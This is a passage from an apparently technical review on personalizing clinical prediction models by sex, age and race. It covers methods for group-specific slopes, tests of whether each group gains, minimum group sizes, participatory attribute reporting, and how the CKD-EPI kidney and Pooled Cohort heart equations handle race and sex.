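| Glaucoma scans | race | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.828 |

On the skin lesion data, separate final layers did not beat the generic model. The difference for age is within the variation between runs, but the AUC of the worse-off age group fell from 0.751 to 0.737. Tan and colleagues attribute this result to the uneven group sizes in these data. On the glaucoma data, which have equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients, separate layers did much better than the generic model.

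FairSDE changes the features as well as the final layer. During training, extra loss terms encourage the network to compute features that reveal a patient's group and are similar for patients with the same group and diagnosis. Each group then gets its own final layer, which together with the network forms the group's expert. The developer compares each expert with the generic model on validation patients and uses the better one for that group.

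This last step is simple and would work with any method in this section. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it kept every average at or above the generic model's, but in individual runs it sometimes picked the worse model for a group. One run on the glaucoma data used the expert where the generic model did slightly better on the test patients (0.838 against 0.837), and another used the generic model where the expert was better. The data had only 300 validation patients, so choices between nearly equal models were partly luck. FairSDE also chose only between its own expert and the generic model, so on the glaucoma scans it missed the separate final layers, which did better than either.

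Tan and colleagues also tried a second selection rule that narrows the performance gap between groups. In one run, it gave the better-off group the generic model, with an AUC of 0.820, although the expert would have reached 0.831. Neither group did worse than before, but the better-off group missed an improvement only because the rule favors a smaller gap.

Craig and colleagues combine boosted trees with group slopes. They train the trees on everyone, treat each tree's output as a feature, and use the pretrained lasso to give each group its own weights on the trees. This improved on ordinary boosting in a simulation, but they had generated the outcomes from those same trees, which favors the method.

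### Inferring the groups from the data

Sex, age band or race may be the wrong way to divide patients whose slopes differ. Several recent methods search the data for better groups.

Craig and colleagues grow a small decision tree on a few clinical variables and run the pretrained lasso on its branches. They used blood measurements and genetic data to predict heart attacks in 64,722 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The tree used age, sex and a genetic risk score to form three groups. Heart attack risk was 17% among men with high genetic risk, and 5% and 2.7% in the other two groups. The pretrained lasso had a 4–5% higher AUC than an overall model without groups. Much of this advantage may come from the group intercepts, because it was about the same at every α and the groups' risks differ widely.

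Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, learn the groups and the models together, without any group attribute. A small neural network assigns each person to one of two or more groups, and each group has its own logistic regression. Training adjusts both so that people do better with their own group's model than with the others. On five data sets, the accuracy on held-out people was:

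| Data | People | Attribute | Generic | Separate models by attribute | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,842 | race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Rearrest | 7,214 | race | 63.8% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Violent rearrest | 4,743 | race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Separate models for each race, sex or age group did worse than the generic model every time, and learned groups did better, but the baselines look weak. In the German credit data of Carrizosa and colleagues, 70% of applicants have the same label, so predicting that label for everyone would have beaten the separate models. Cai and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best for their own method and used the same learning rates for the others. Using a neural network to choose among logistic regressions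 is also more flexible than fitting a single one, so some of the gain would probably come from that flexibility rather than from the groups.

They also tried to describe the learned groups in the rearrest data by race, sex and age. Models trained on groups defined by that description reached 62.5%, against 64.7% for the learned groups in the same comparison, so those three attributes capture little of the learned grouping.

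Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, infer groups from a classifier's mistakes. Their neural network first learns to classify images, then sends the images it got right to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, each with its own final layers. This process can be repeated. It is useful when a network relies on a shortcut, such as recognizing water birds by the water behind them. In a data set of land and water birds, 82% of the land birds photographed over water ended up in a hard branch. Garg and colleagues explain that images that contradict the shortcut can cause most of the errors even when they are rare. If 5% of the images contradict the shortcut and the network follows it 98% of the time, those images make up 72% of the errors.

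Medical outcomes are much noisier. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients, and the model is wrong for 40% of them and 20% of everyone else. The group then accounts for under 10% of the errors, so a branch trained on the errors would be trained mostly on patients outside the group whose outcomes were hard to predict.

Inferring the groups also changes whom a guarantee protects. Cai and colleagues apply rationality and envy-freeness to the groups that their method infers. If women over 60 are spread across several of these groups, they can lose even when every inferred group gains.

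## Checking that every group gains

Any of these fitting methods can leave some group worse off, so a developer still has to check the finished model group by group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues set two conditions for this, which they call fair use. The name comes from copyright law, where fair use covers the cases in which someone may use a work without asking its owner. Here it covers the cases in which a model may use people's attributes without asking them. For every group g, on new patients:

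$$\text{error}_g(\text{own}) \le \text{error}_g(\text{generic})$$

$$\text{error}_g(\text{own}) \le \text{error}_g(g') \quad \text{for every other group } g'$$

"Own" means the predictions members of g get when they report their true group, and g′ means the predictions they would get if they reported group g′. The two conditions are rationality and envy-freeness, which Ustun, Liu and Parkes use to choose among trees of separate models. Suriyakumar and colleagues apply them to any personalized model, including one with only group intercepts.

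A group can fail one condition and meet the other. Among the 56 people in the earlier example, adding intercepts raised group B's errors from 0 to 8, which violates rationality. But members of B would get 12 errors if they posed as members of A or C, so they have no reason to envy either group. Conversely, a small group with its own noisy slopes may do better with them than under the generic model, but better still with the slopes of the neighboring age band.

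Checking both conditions takes one extra training run, for the generic model. To check envy-freeness, the developer only has to change the reported group in the input and recompute the predictions. Both checks should use the error measure that matters in use, not the log loss minimized in training.

### A test for harm and a test for gain

The gains that a developer measures on held-out patients are estimates, and a group of 50 can seem to lose by chance. A one-sided significance test can address either of two questions:

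| | Null hypothesis | Alternative | A significant result is evidence that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for harm | gain ≥ 0 | gain < 0 | personalization harms the group |
| Test for gain | gain ≤ 0 | gain > 0 | personalization helps the group |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the test for harm but give the hypotheses for the test for gain. A developer who copied their formula would flag the groups that personalization helps. Joren and colleagues state both tests correctly. They use the test for harm to count the groups that a finished model hurts, and the test for gain to decide whether to request an attribute.

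The choice of test matters most when the evidence is weak. Under the test for harm, the personalized model stays in use unless the data show that it hurts a group, while under the test for gain, the group keeps the generic model unless the data show a benefit. The test for gain suits attributes that are sensitive or expensive to collect. Cornelis and colleagues mostly test for gain, but they advise reversing the test for a model that is already in use and may be harming someone.

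The bootstrap works for any measure of performance. The developer draws as many patients as the group has in the held-out data, with replacement, keeping both models' predictions for each patient together. The developer then computes the group's gain in this resample and repeats the procedure, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the resamples show a gain of zero or more, that is evidence of harm at the 5% level.

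For the error rate, McNemar's test is more powerful because it uses only the patients on whom the two models disagree. Suppose a group has 200 held-out patients and the models disagree on 30. The generic model is right for 21 of them and the personalized model for 9, so the gain is (9 − 21)/200, or −6 percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right for any of the 30 patients, and the generic model would have a 2.1% chance of being right for 21 or more. This is significant evidence of harm.

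The same arithmetic limits what a test can detect in a small group. The 48 women under 30 in the apnea data contribute only about ten test patients. If the models differ on three of them, the p-value is at least 1/8, even if all three results favor the same model. Significance at the 5% level takes at least five such patients, even when they all favor the same model.

#### Several groups at once

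Testing six groups takes 6 tests of rationality and 30 of envy-freeness. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the 5% significance level to 0.14% for 36 tests. To reach that level, a group needs at least ten patients on whom the models differ, even if all the differences are in the same direction.

Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that every group gains, the developer needs a significant gain in each one. This requires no correction, because if the claim is false, some group doesn't gain, and that group passes its own test at most 5% of the time. But if six independent tests each have 80% power, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly twice as many patients per group.

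Testing several groups for harm can produce false alarms. Suriyakumar et al. and Joren et al. both test at the 10% level. At that level, if six groups have a true gain of exactly zero, at least one will look harmed 47% of the time. Correcting for multiple tests removes most of these false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. Missing a harmed patient group is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a developer might leave the harm tests uncorrected and check any alarm on new patients.

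### Logistic models on six clinical data sets

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared one-hot columns, crossed intercepts and separate models on the six medical data sets whose AUCs appear above. Only the separate models have group-specific slopes. The table shows how much each method reduces test error relative to the generic model, in percentage points, so a negative number means more errors.

| Data | One-hot, everyone | Crossed, everyone | Separate, everyone | Crossed, worst group | Separate, worst group | Separate, best group |
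|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | −1.3 | −1.3 | +2.6 | −9.9 | −8.4 | +10.6 |
| Sleep apnea | −1.0 | −0.7 | +7.0 | −7.8 | −7.8 | +21.7 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −3.1 | −8.6 | +13.0 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| Intensive care, SAPS II | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −12.2 | −23.3 | +3.5 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC | −0.2 | 0.0 | +3.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +20.8 |

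Separate models lowered the overall error on five of the six data sets. One-hot columns lowered it on one, the MIMIC shock data, by 0.3 points, or about three of some 1,060 test patients. In the apnea data, one-hot columns lowered the training error by a point but raised the error on held-out patients by a point. Among those held-out patients, no group gained, and one group's error rose by 9.6 points.

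Intercepts may have performed poorly partly because of how the data were prepared. Suriyakumar and colleagues first balanced the shares of cases and non-cases across the groups, so that differences in these shares wouldn't produce trivial violations. A group intercept mainly corrects for such differences, so the experiment probably understates how much intercepts help in ordinary clinical data. The error rates also differ from those in a clinic. The generic apnea model misclassifies about 33% of test patients, while predicting "no apnea" for everyone would be wrong for 23% of patients in the original data.

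Despite their overall gains, the separate models raised some group's error on five of the six data sets, by between 0.6 and 23.3 points. The largest rise was in the SAPS II data, where the overall error fell slightly, so the group must have been too small to affect the total. On the eICU data, error fell by 13.0 points for one group and rose by 8.6 points for another.

Separate models also made calibration worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bins of patients with similar predicted risk. Compared with the generic model, it rose on all six data sets, by 0.3 points on the two intensive care data sets and by 6.3 points on the heart data. In one SAPS II group it rose by 19.1 points. Overfitting is a likely cause. A clinic that wants risks and not just yes-or-no answers should therefore recalibrate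 separate models before using them, or shrink their slopes.

The counts of significant gains and harms in the same results are hard to use, and the sizes of the changes are a better guide. For one-hot columns on the apnea data, the counts are 6 gains and 4 harms, although there are only six groups and the best group's gain was 0.0.

No technique was always the safest. On the eICU data, for example, the one-hot model harmed older men, and switching to crossed intercepts ended that harm but harmed older women instead.

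### Neural networks and random forests

Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with small neural networks (two hidden layers of five and two units) and with random forests of 100 trees, and added data on kidney injury. These are the gains of separate models over a generic model of the same type:

| Data | Networks, everyone | Networks, worst group | Forests, everyone | Forests, worst group |
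|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | +13.2 | +7.1 | −1.3 | −18.6 |
| Sleep apnea | −8.1 | −50.5 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | −3.5 | −10.3 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
| Intensive care, SAPS II | +12.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC | +2.8 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Kidney injury | −3.7 | −16.3 | +7.8 | +3.1 |

The networks' results are weak evidence about personalization, because several networks hardly learned anything. The generic network on the SAPS II data was wrong for about 62% of patients and had an AUC of 0.19, so it ranked patients nearly backwards. Adding crossed group columns cut its error by 39 percentage points, the largest gain in the study, but the new error of 22.5% was still higher than the 18.9% of a generic logistic regression. A gain over a bad generic model is easy to get, so a developer should first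 make sure that the generic model is as good as the data allow.

Separate random forests did much better. They lowered the overall error on six of the seven data sets and harmed no group on five. They also beat forests with one-hot group columns on the same six data sets. This may be partly because a forest usually considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so it often leaves out the group columns when there are dozens of others.

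Some of these gains may come from test data leaking into the training data. If the groups were balanced by duplicating patients before the test data was set aside, copies of the same patient could have ended up in both sets. Separate models would benefit most, since they can memorize the few patients in a small group. The paper doesn't describe how the groups were balanced. It gives two sizes for the kidney data, 2,066 and 1,722 patients, and two for the MIMIC intensive care data, 25,366 and 21,139. Both ratios are about 1.2, which duplication would explain, though other processing steps might too. The direction of the results agrees with the theory for large groups, but the size of the gains in small groups needs confirmation elsewhere.

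### Deaths after kidney injury

The kidney data come from intensive care patients with acute kidney injury who received continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock. The model uses 78 features, such as laboratory tests and a score for organ failure, to predict whether the patient dies. About half (51.1%) did. Suriyakumar and colleagues added sex and race as one-hot columns to a logistic regression, and also trained a separate model for each combination:

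| Group | Error, generic | Error, one-hot | Gain, one-hot | Gain, separate | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% | +3.5 | +33.1 | separate |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% | +2.0 | +2.0 | one-hot or separate |
| Other women | 27.0% | 20.4% | +6.6 | +9.1 | separate |
| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% | −2.7 | +15.6 | separate |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% | +8.1 | +3.7 | one-hot |
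| Other men | 23.4% | 25.3% | −1.9 | +1.3 | separate |

One-hot columns lowered the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it for Black men and for men of other races, and both increases were statistically significant. The AUC for Black men rose by 0.020 even though their error rate got worse. White men's error fell by 8.1 points, but their calibration error grew by 1.4. A developer who picks a measure after seeing all three can make almost any group look helped or harmed, so the measure has to be chosen first.

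The figures for Black women suggest that their slopes differ. The generic model's error rate for them was above 50%, and its AUC was about 0.43. The one-hot model raised the AUC only to 0.443, as expected from adding only an intercept, while the separate model reached about 0.75. However, the table doesn't include group sizes. If Black women made up 5% of the patients, the test data would contain about 20 of them, and an error rate of 50% would have a standard error of 11 points.

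#### Giving each group its best model

The simplest remedy is to give Black men and men of other races the generic model, which removes both harms without new training. A more ambitious remedy is to give each group whichever of the three models has the lowest error for it. Every group in the table then gains, from 1.3 points for men of other races to 33.1 for Black women.

Those gains would be valid only if the model were chosen on one set of patients and the gain measured on another, as in Li and Brunskill's test. If the same patients are used for both, the measured gain can't be negative, because the generic model is one of the three options.

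The bias can be large. Suppose three models are equally good for a group with 20 test patients, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 30% of these patients. The difference between two measured error rates then has a standard deviation of √(0.3/20), or 12 percentage points. The model with the lowest measured error will appear to beat the generic model by about 7 points on average, although the true gain is zero.

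The remedy is to split the held-out patients, choose each group's model on one part and measure its gain on the other. FairSDE chooses between its two models on validation patients for the same reason. If a group is too small to split, the developer can use nested cross-validation, which trains and chooses the models on four fifths of the data, measures the gain on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Every patient is then used for both choosing and measuring, but never to measure the gain of a model they helped choose.

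### The smallest gain, and how many people it takes to measure it

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, reduce the check to a single number, the benefit of personalization. It is the smallest gain of any group:

$$\gamma = \min_g \text{gain}_g$$

If γ is positive, every group gains, and if it is negative, at least one loses. They give an example with census data on 49,440 people, half for training and half for auditing, and eight groups by sex, race and immigration status. One-hot columns lowered the overall error by 0.2 points in the audit half, but γ was −2.8 points because the error rose by that much for a group of 667 nonwhite men. Small groups' gains also changed sign between the halves. Nonwhite women with the same immigration status as these men gained 1.1 points in the training half and lost 1.2 in the audit half, where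 there were 248 of them.

The smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, because it often comes from a group whose estimate fell low by chance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore ask how well any test could tell a γ below zero from a γ of at least ε, the smallest gain worth having. They measure a test by its probability of error, the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, which is 50% for a coin toss.

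They find that even with data on all 8 billion people on Earth and an ε of one point, no test is reliable for every possible population once a model has 19 yes-or-no attributes. With 50,000 people, the limit is three attributes. They also offer a rule of thumb that each group should have more people than there are groups. This is far too lenient as a guide to sample size, since four groups of five people satisfy it.

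The exact limits need a correction. The lower bound on the error in their paper rises from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19, but the best test can't be wrong more than half the time, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The bound probably lacks a factor of one half, which would lower their 50% threshold to 25%. Cornelis and colleagues extend this work to other outcomes and unequal groups, and the error in their bound can't exceed 50%.

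#### A formula for the minimum group size

For k yes-or-no attributes, which define 2^k groups of equal size, Cornelis and colleagues show that keeping their lower bound on the error at or below v takes at least this many held-out people per group:

$$m = \frac{\log\left(1 + 4\cdot 2^k\,(1-2v)^2\right)}{\log(1+\varepsilon^2)}$$

With v = 25%, the numerator simplifies to log(1 + 2^k). For two attributes, such as sex and a split by age, this equals log 5, or 1.61. If ε is one point, the denominator is about 0.0001, so each group needs about 16,000 people. If ε is five points, each group needs 645.

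| Attributes | Groups | ε = 1 point | ε = 2 points | ε = 5 points | ε = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 2,750 | 440 | 110 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,100 | 4,020 | 645 | 162 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 5,490 | 880 | 221 |

The number of held-out people needed per group grows slowly with the number of attributes, but each added attribute doubles the number of groups. Checking for a one-point gain with three attributes takes about 176,000 people in all. By this formula, 50,000 people are enough for one attribute at a one-point gain but not for three attributes, and 8 billion are enough for 16.

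These are minimums: with fewer people, every test has an error above 25% for some population, but having that many doesn't guarantee a good test. An error of 25% is also a lenient standard. A conventional test with 5% false alarms and 80% power has an error of 12.5%, and requiring that for two attributes raises the minimum to about 23,000 people for one point and 922 for five.

On the other hand, the formula assumes the worst pair of models, in which one is right and the other wrong for every patient. Real models agree on most patients. If exactly one of them is right for a share q of the group, the theorem replaces ε² with ε²/q in the formula. For q = 15%, the minimum for two attributes falls from about 16,000 to 2,400 for a one-point gain and from 645 to 97 for a five-point gain. A developer can estimate q from the held-out data before deciding whether a test is worth running.

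#### Predicting long hospital stays

Cornelis and colleagues apply this to intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III data. A neural network predicts whether a stay lasts more than three days, and the hospital wonders whether to add age (18 to 45, or older) and race (White or not) as inputs. They set ε at 0.002, or 0.2 points. On the 13,337 test patients, the results were:

| Group | Patients | Gain in error (points) |
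|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 |
| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 |
| Nonwhite, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 |

Both nonwhite groups appear to lose, and γ is −2.16 points. But the lower bound on any test's error is above 40% here, so no test can reliably tell whether all four groups gain. According to the formula, a reliable test would need at least about 400,000 patients per group if the groups were equal in size. They conclude that the hospital would probably keep the generic model.

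The loss for young nonwhite patients, 15 of 696 people, is suggestive but not conclusive. If exactly one of the two models were right on 15% of these patients, the loss would be about 1.5 standard errors. Testing for harm in this one group needs far fewer patients than establishing a gain of 0.2 points in all four.

The same data gave a clearer result when the network predicted the length of the stay itself. Every group gained, and the lower bound fell below 5% because the two models' squared errors for a given patient were usually close together. The smallest gain was 0.0021, just above the threshold of 0.002, which Cornelis and colleagues equate to about 0.06 days per patient. They count this as a success, but the low bound is weak support, since it only means that nobody has shown a reliable test to be impossible. Their rule of accepting when the estimated γ reaches ε can also reject a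 model that gives every group the required gain. If four groups each have a true gain of exactly ε, all four estimates reach it only about one time in 16.

A large estimated gain can still be hard to confirm. Cornelis and colleagues also measured how well a model's most important features alone reproduce its full prediction of the length of stay. The smallest group gain on this measure was 0.19, about 90 times the smallest gain in prediction, but individual values varied so much that the lower bound exceeded 40%.

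For a yes-or-no outcome, a developer can often get a more precise comparison from the squared error or log loss of the predicted risks than from the error rate, which only reflects whether each prediction crossed the threshold. An improvement in log loss doesn't guarantee better decisions, though, so the developer should still report the change in error rate.

### When the data can't settle it

For many groups in medicine, the honest result of the check is that nobody knows whether they gain. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this often, because the effects were small or the groups were. A developer then has several options:

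- **Get more out of the existing data.** With five-fold cross-validation, all 48 women under 30 serve as test patients instead of ten. That is still too few for small gains, but it would reveal a large loss.
- **Use fewer attributes or coarser groups.** Merging the age bands in the apnea data leaves two groups, with 475 women and 677 men. The check then can't detect harm to older women in particular.
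- **Choose a default before looking.** Where an attribute is sensitive, expensive or a poor stand-in for something else, the generic model is the safer default. Where it is already on file and good outside evidence shows that a slope differs, keeping the group slope is reasonable.
- **Report the interval.** As with slope differences, a range such as "between −9 and +12 points" is more informative than "no significant harm".

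Defaulting to the generic model for some groups still requires collecting the attribute that the developer meant to do without. For example, the hospital has to know which patients are Black men to give them the generic kidney model. One way around this is to let the patients decide.

#### Letting people choose

Joren and colleagues design participatory systems, in which people decide at prediction time whether to report an attribute. Anyone who declines gets a prediction from a model at least as good as the generic one, and reporting an attribute should improve the expected accuracy. Of the three versions they describe, the minimal system lets people choose between one personalized model and the generic model. The flat system lets people report any subset of the attributes. The sequential system asks for one attribute at a time and shows the estimated gain before each answer.

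To build one, the developer trains a pool of models, including some trained on a single group's data, and gives each reporting option the best model in the pool. A test for gain on separate validation patients then removes the options that don't reliably improve predictions, so the system never asks for information it can't put to use. On held-out patients, logistic regressions gave these error rates:

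| Data | One-hot | Minimal | Sequential | Groups harmed, one-hot | Groups harmed, sequential | Attributes requested, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 1 | 0 | 58% |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 3 | 1 | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 1 | 0 | 75% |
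| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 4 | 0 | 58% |
| Intensive care, SAPS II | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 75% |

Opting out removed the significant harms but, as the minimal system shows, barely changed the overall error. Most of the improvement came from the larger pool of models, in which groups can have their own slopes. The figures for the eICU data are hard to reconcile with those of Suriyakumar and colleagues, who found that separate logistic regressions raised the error there. Joren and colleagues also used race to define the groups and chose each group's model from a large pool, but they halved the error with about 170 patients per group, and others should replicate that result before anyone relies on it.

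How the system presents the gains matters too. In the flat system for the SAPS II data, people with HIV would see a gain of 3.7 points for reporting their HIV status and 16.7 for reporting both that and their age. They might conclude that reporting age gains everyone with HIV another 13 points. The sequential system estimates a gain from reporting age of 21.5 points for those over 30 and none for younger people, so it doesn't ask younger people their age.

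When patients decline to report an attribute, some developers guess it from similar patients. This is worse than using a generic model, because a wrong guess gives the person another group's predictions. On the eICU data, a wrong guess could raise the error of the worst-affected group by 4.6 points.

The gains that participatory systems display are estimates, and for small groups they are as noisy as in any other check. The test for gain will also remove most options for small groups, which keeps them on the generic model even when their own slopes would serve them better. The design also assumes that people want accurate predictions, but a patient hoping for a high place on a transplant list may prefer one that overstates the risk of organ failure.

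People who withhold their attributes probably differ from those who report them, so a developer who retrains or re-tests on data from actual use would get biased results. Joren and colleagues suggest asking people separately whether they will share the attribute to improve the system, or weighting the records to match the groups' shares in the original data. They regard the weighting as an open problem.

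## How kidney and heart risk equations handled sex and race

US doctors use several equations that take sex or race as an input, and the equations' developers have tried group intercepts, group slopes and separate models for each group. Doctors compare each equation's result with a cut-off to make a yes-or-no decision. An estimated kidney filtration rate below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, and an estimated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke above 7.5% prompts a discussion of statins.

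### One equation for kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the body, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. People with more muscle have more creatinine in their blood at the same filtration rate. The equations included age, sex and race as rough stand-ins for muscle mass.

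The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published this equation in 2009:

$$\text{GFR} = 141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\,[\text{woman}] \times 1.159\,[\text{Black}]$$

Here c is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. The turning point κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the exponent α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. On the log scale, the factors become constants and the exponents become slopes, so being Black changes only the intercept, by log 1.159, or about 0.148, while sex changes the intercept, the turning point and the slope below it.

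For a Black woman aged 60 with a creatinine of 1.1, the terms have these effects:

| Equation | Estimated GFR |
|---|---|
| 2009, as published | 63 |
| 2009, without the constant for Black patients | 55 |
| 2009, without the constant for women | 62 |
| 2009, with the men's terms throughout | 84 |
| 2021, which has no race term | 58 |

Whether she is classified as having chronic kidney disease depends on the race constant. The sex-specific slope does not affect her estimate, because both sexes have the exponent −1.209 above the turning points. Even at a creatinine of 0.5, where the slopes differ, the estimate for a non-Black woman of 60 is 105 with the women's exponent and 108 with the men's. Most of the sex difference comes from the turning points. Above a creatinine of 0.9, they and the small sex constant make a woman's estimate 25% lower than that of a man with the same creatinine and age,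 so the sex terms work as an intercept at the levels where doctors make decisions.

The bend in the 2009 equation's creatinine slope mattered more than its sex-specific slope. An older standard equation used a single exponent for creatinine and typically underestimated filtration by 10.6 units in people with estimates of 60 or more. The 2009 equation reduced that to 3.5. This supports letting a feature's effect curve before letting its slope differ by group.

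#### Dropping the race constant

In 2021, the same group refitted the equation without race:

$$\text{GFR} = 142 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\,[\text{woman}]$$

The turning points stayed the same, and α became −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The group tested this equation on 4,050 people with measured filtration rates, 579 of them Black. It also tested the 2009 equation without the race constant, a version some hospitals were already using. The errors are medians, and "right stage" is the share of people whose estimate puts them in the correct stage of kidney function.

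| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Right stage, Black | Right stage, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 with race constant | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 63.2% | 68.5% |
| 2009, constant left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 2021 with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The two creatinine equations without race have the same gap of 7.6 units between the groups' errors. Leaving out the race constant puts nearly all of the error on Black patients. Refitting moves part of it to everyone else, and the larger a group's share of the data, the smaller its remaining error. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data used to fit the equation, so a refit should raise the common intercept by about 0.315 × 0.148 = 0.047, which raises estimates by about 5%. For the woman in the example,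 the estimate without a race term rose from 55 to 58, or 5.5%. Varying the share of Black participants from 0 to 100% moved the error from one group to the other without changing the gap.

The race constant was not exactly right either. In the test data, a factor of about 1.11 would have closed the gap between the groups, but the equation used 1.159. The change also looks milder on other measures. Under the 2021 equation, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate rose slightly for Black participants, from 85.1% to 87.2%, and fell for the others, from 89.5% to 86.5%.

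The effect on diagnoses was larger than one would expect from these percentages. In a national survey, the 2021 equation raised the share of Black adults with an estimate below 60 from 6.5% to 8.6%, or about 640,000 more people. It lowered the share of other adults below 60 from 6.9% to 5.3%, or about 3.4 million fewer people.

This case is useful for studying intercepts because the outcome is a measured filtration rate, which does not depend on who gets a diagnosis. It can't show whether Black patients need a different slope for creatinine, since none of these equations has one. The 2009 developers included an interaction only if its p-value was below 0.001 and it reduced the prediction error by at least 2%.

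### Four equations for heart disease

The Pooled Cohort Equations are separate models for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2014) introduced them to estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease in people aged 40 to 79. People who are neither Black nor White get the White equation, so their risk is estimated with another group's slopes.

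The samples were very uneven, with 11,240 White women, 9,098 White men, 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men. Each equation has the form

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\,\exp(z - \bar z)}$$

where z is the weighted sum of a person's features, z̄ is the group's average sum and S is the share of the group expected to remain free of events for ten years at that average. Several weights change with age. For a man of 46, the published coefficients give these slopes:

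| Feature | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol (log) | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| HDL, the "good" cholesterol (log) | −1.22 | −0.31 |
| Untreated systolic blood pressure (log) | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Smoking | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Diabetes | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Blood pressure and diabetes have about the same weight in the equations for White and Black men, but cholesterol has more than five times as much weight in the equation for White men. Which equation gives the higher risk therefore depends on the patient's other features. A 46-year-old male smoker with an untreated blood pressure of 108, cholesterol of 262 and HDL of 33 has a risk of 10.9% by the White equation and 6.7% by the Black one. For a nonsmoker with the same age and blood pressure but cholesterol of 170 and HDL of 50, the risks are 1.3% and 3.1%.

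Part of this difference probably comes from the sample sizes. The developers added a product of a feature and age only if it passed a significance test, or came close and improved the fit. The White men's equation has three such products and the Black men's has none. For White men, the effect of smoking falls from 0.96 at age 46 to 0.21 at age 70, while for Black men it is 0.55 at every age. Age is unlikely to change the effects of other features in one group and not at all in the other. A test on 1,647 Black men is much more likely to miss an interaction than a test on 9,098 White men, so a seemingly neutral selection rule gave the two groups models with different terms.

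#### Testing for overfitting

Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, suspected that the small samples had produced implausible estimates. They computed each Black survey participant's risk with both the Black and the White equations. For an estimated 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible, the Black equation gave less than 70% or more than 250% of the risk that the White equation gave for the same features. The researchers took these cutoffs from earlier data on actual differences between the races.

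They then dropped the oldest study from the data, added two newer ones and built two replacements. One repeated the 2013 method, with four separate models. The other had one logistic regression for women and one for men, each with an intercept for race and products of race and the other features, all under a penalty that shrinks coefficients (an elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with one on squared coefficients). On the 20% of participants they had held out, the results were:

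| Group | People | Slope, 2013 | Slope, four refitted | Slope, two penalized | C, 2013 | C, four refitted | C, two penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4,709 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| White women | 10,275 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Black men | 3,126 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| White men | 8,579 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

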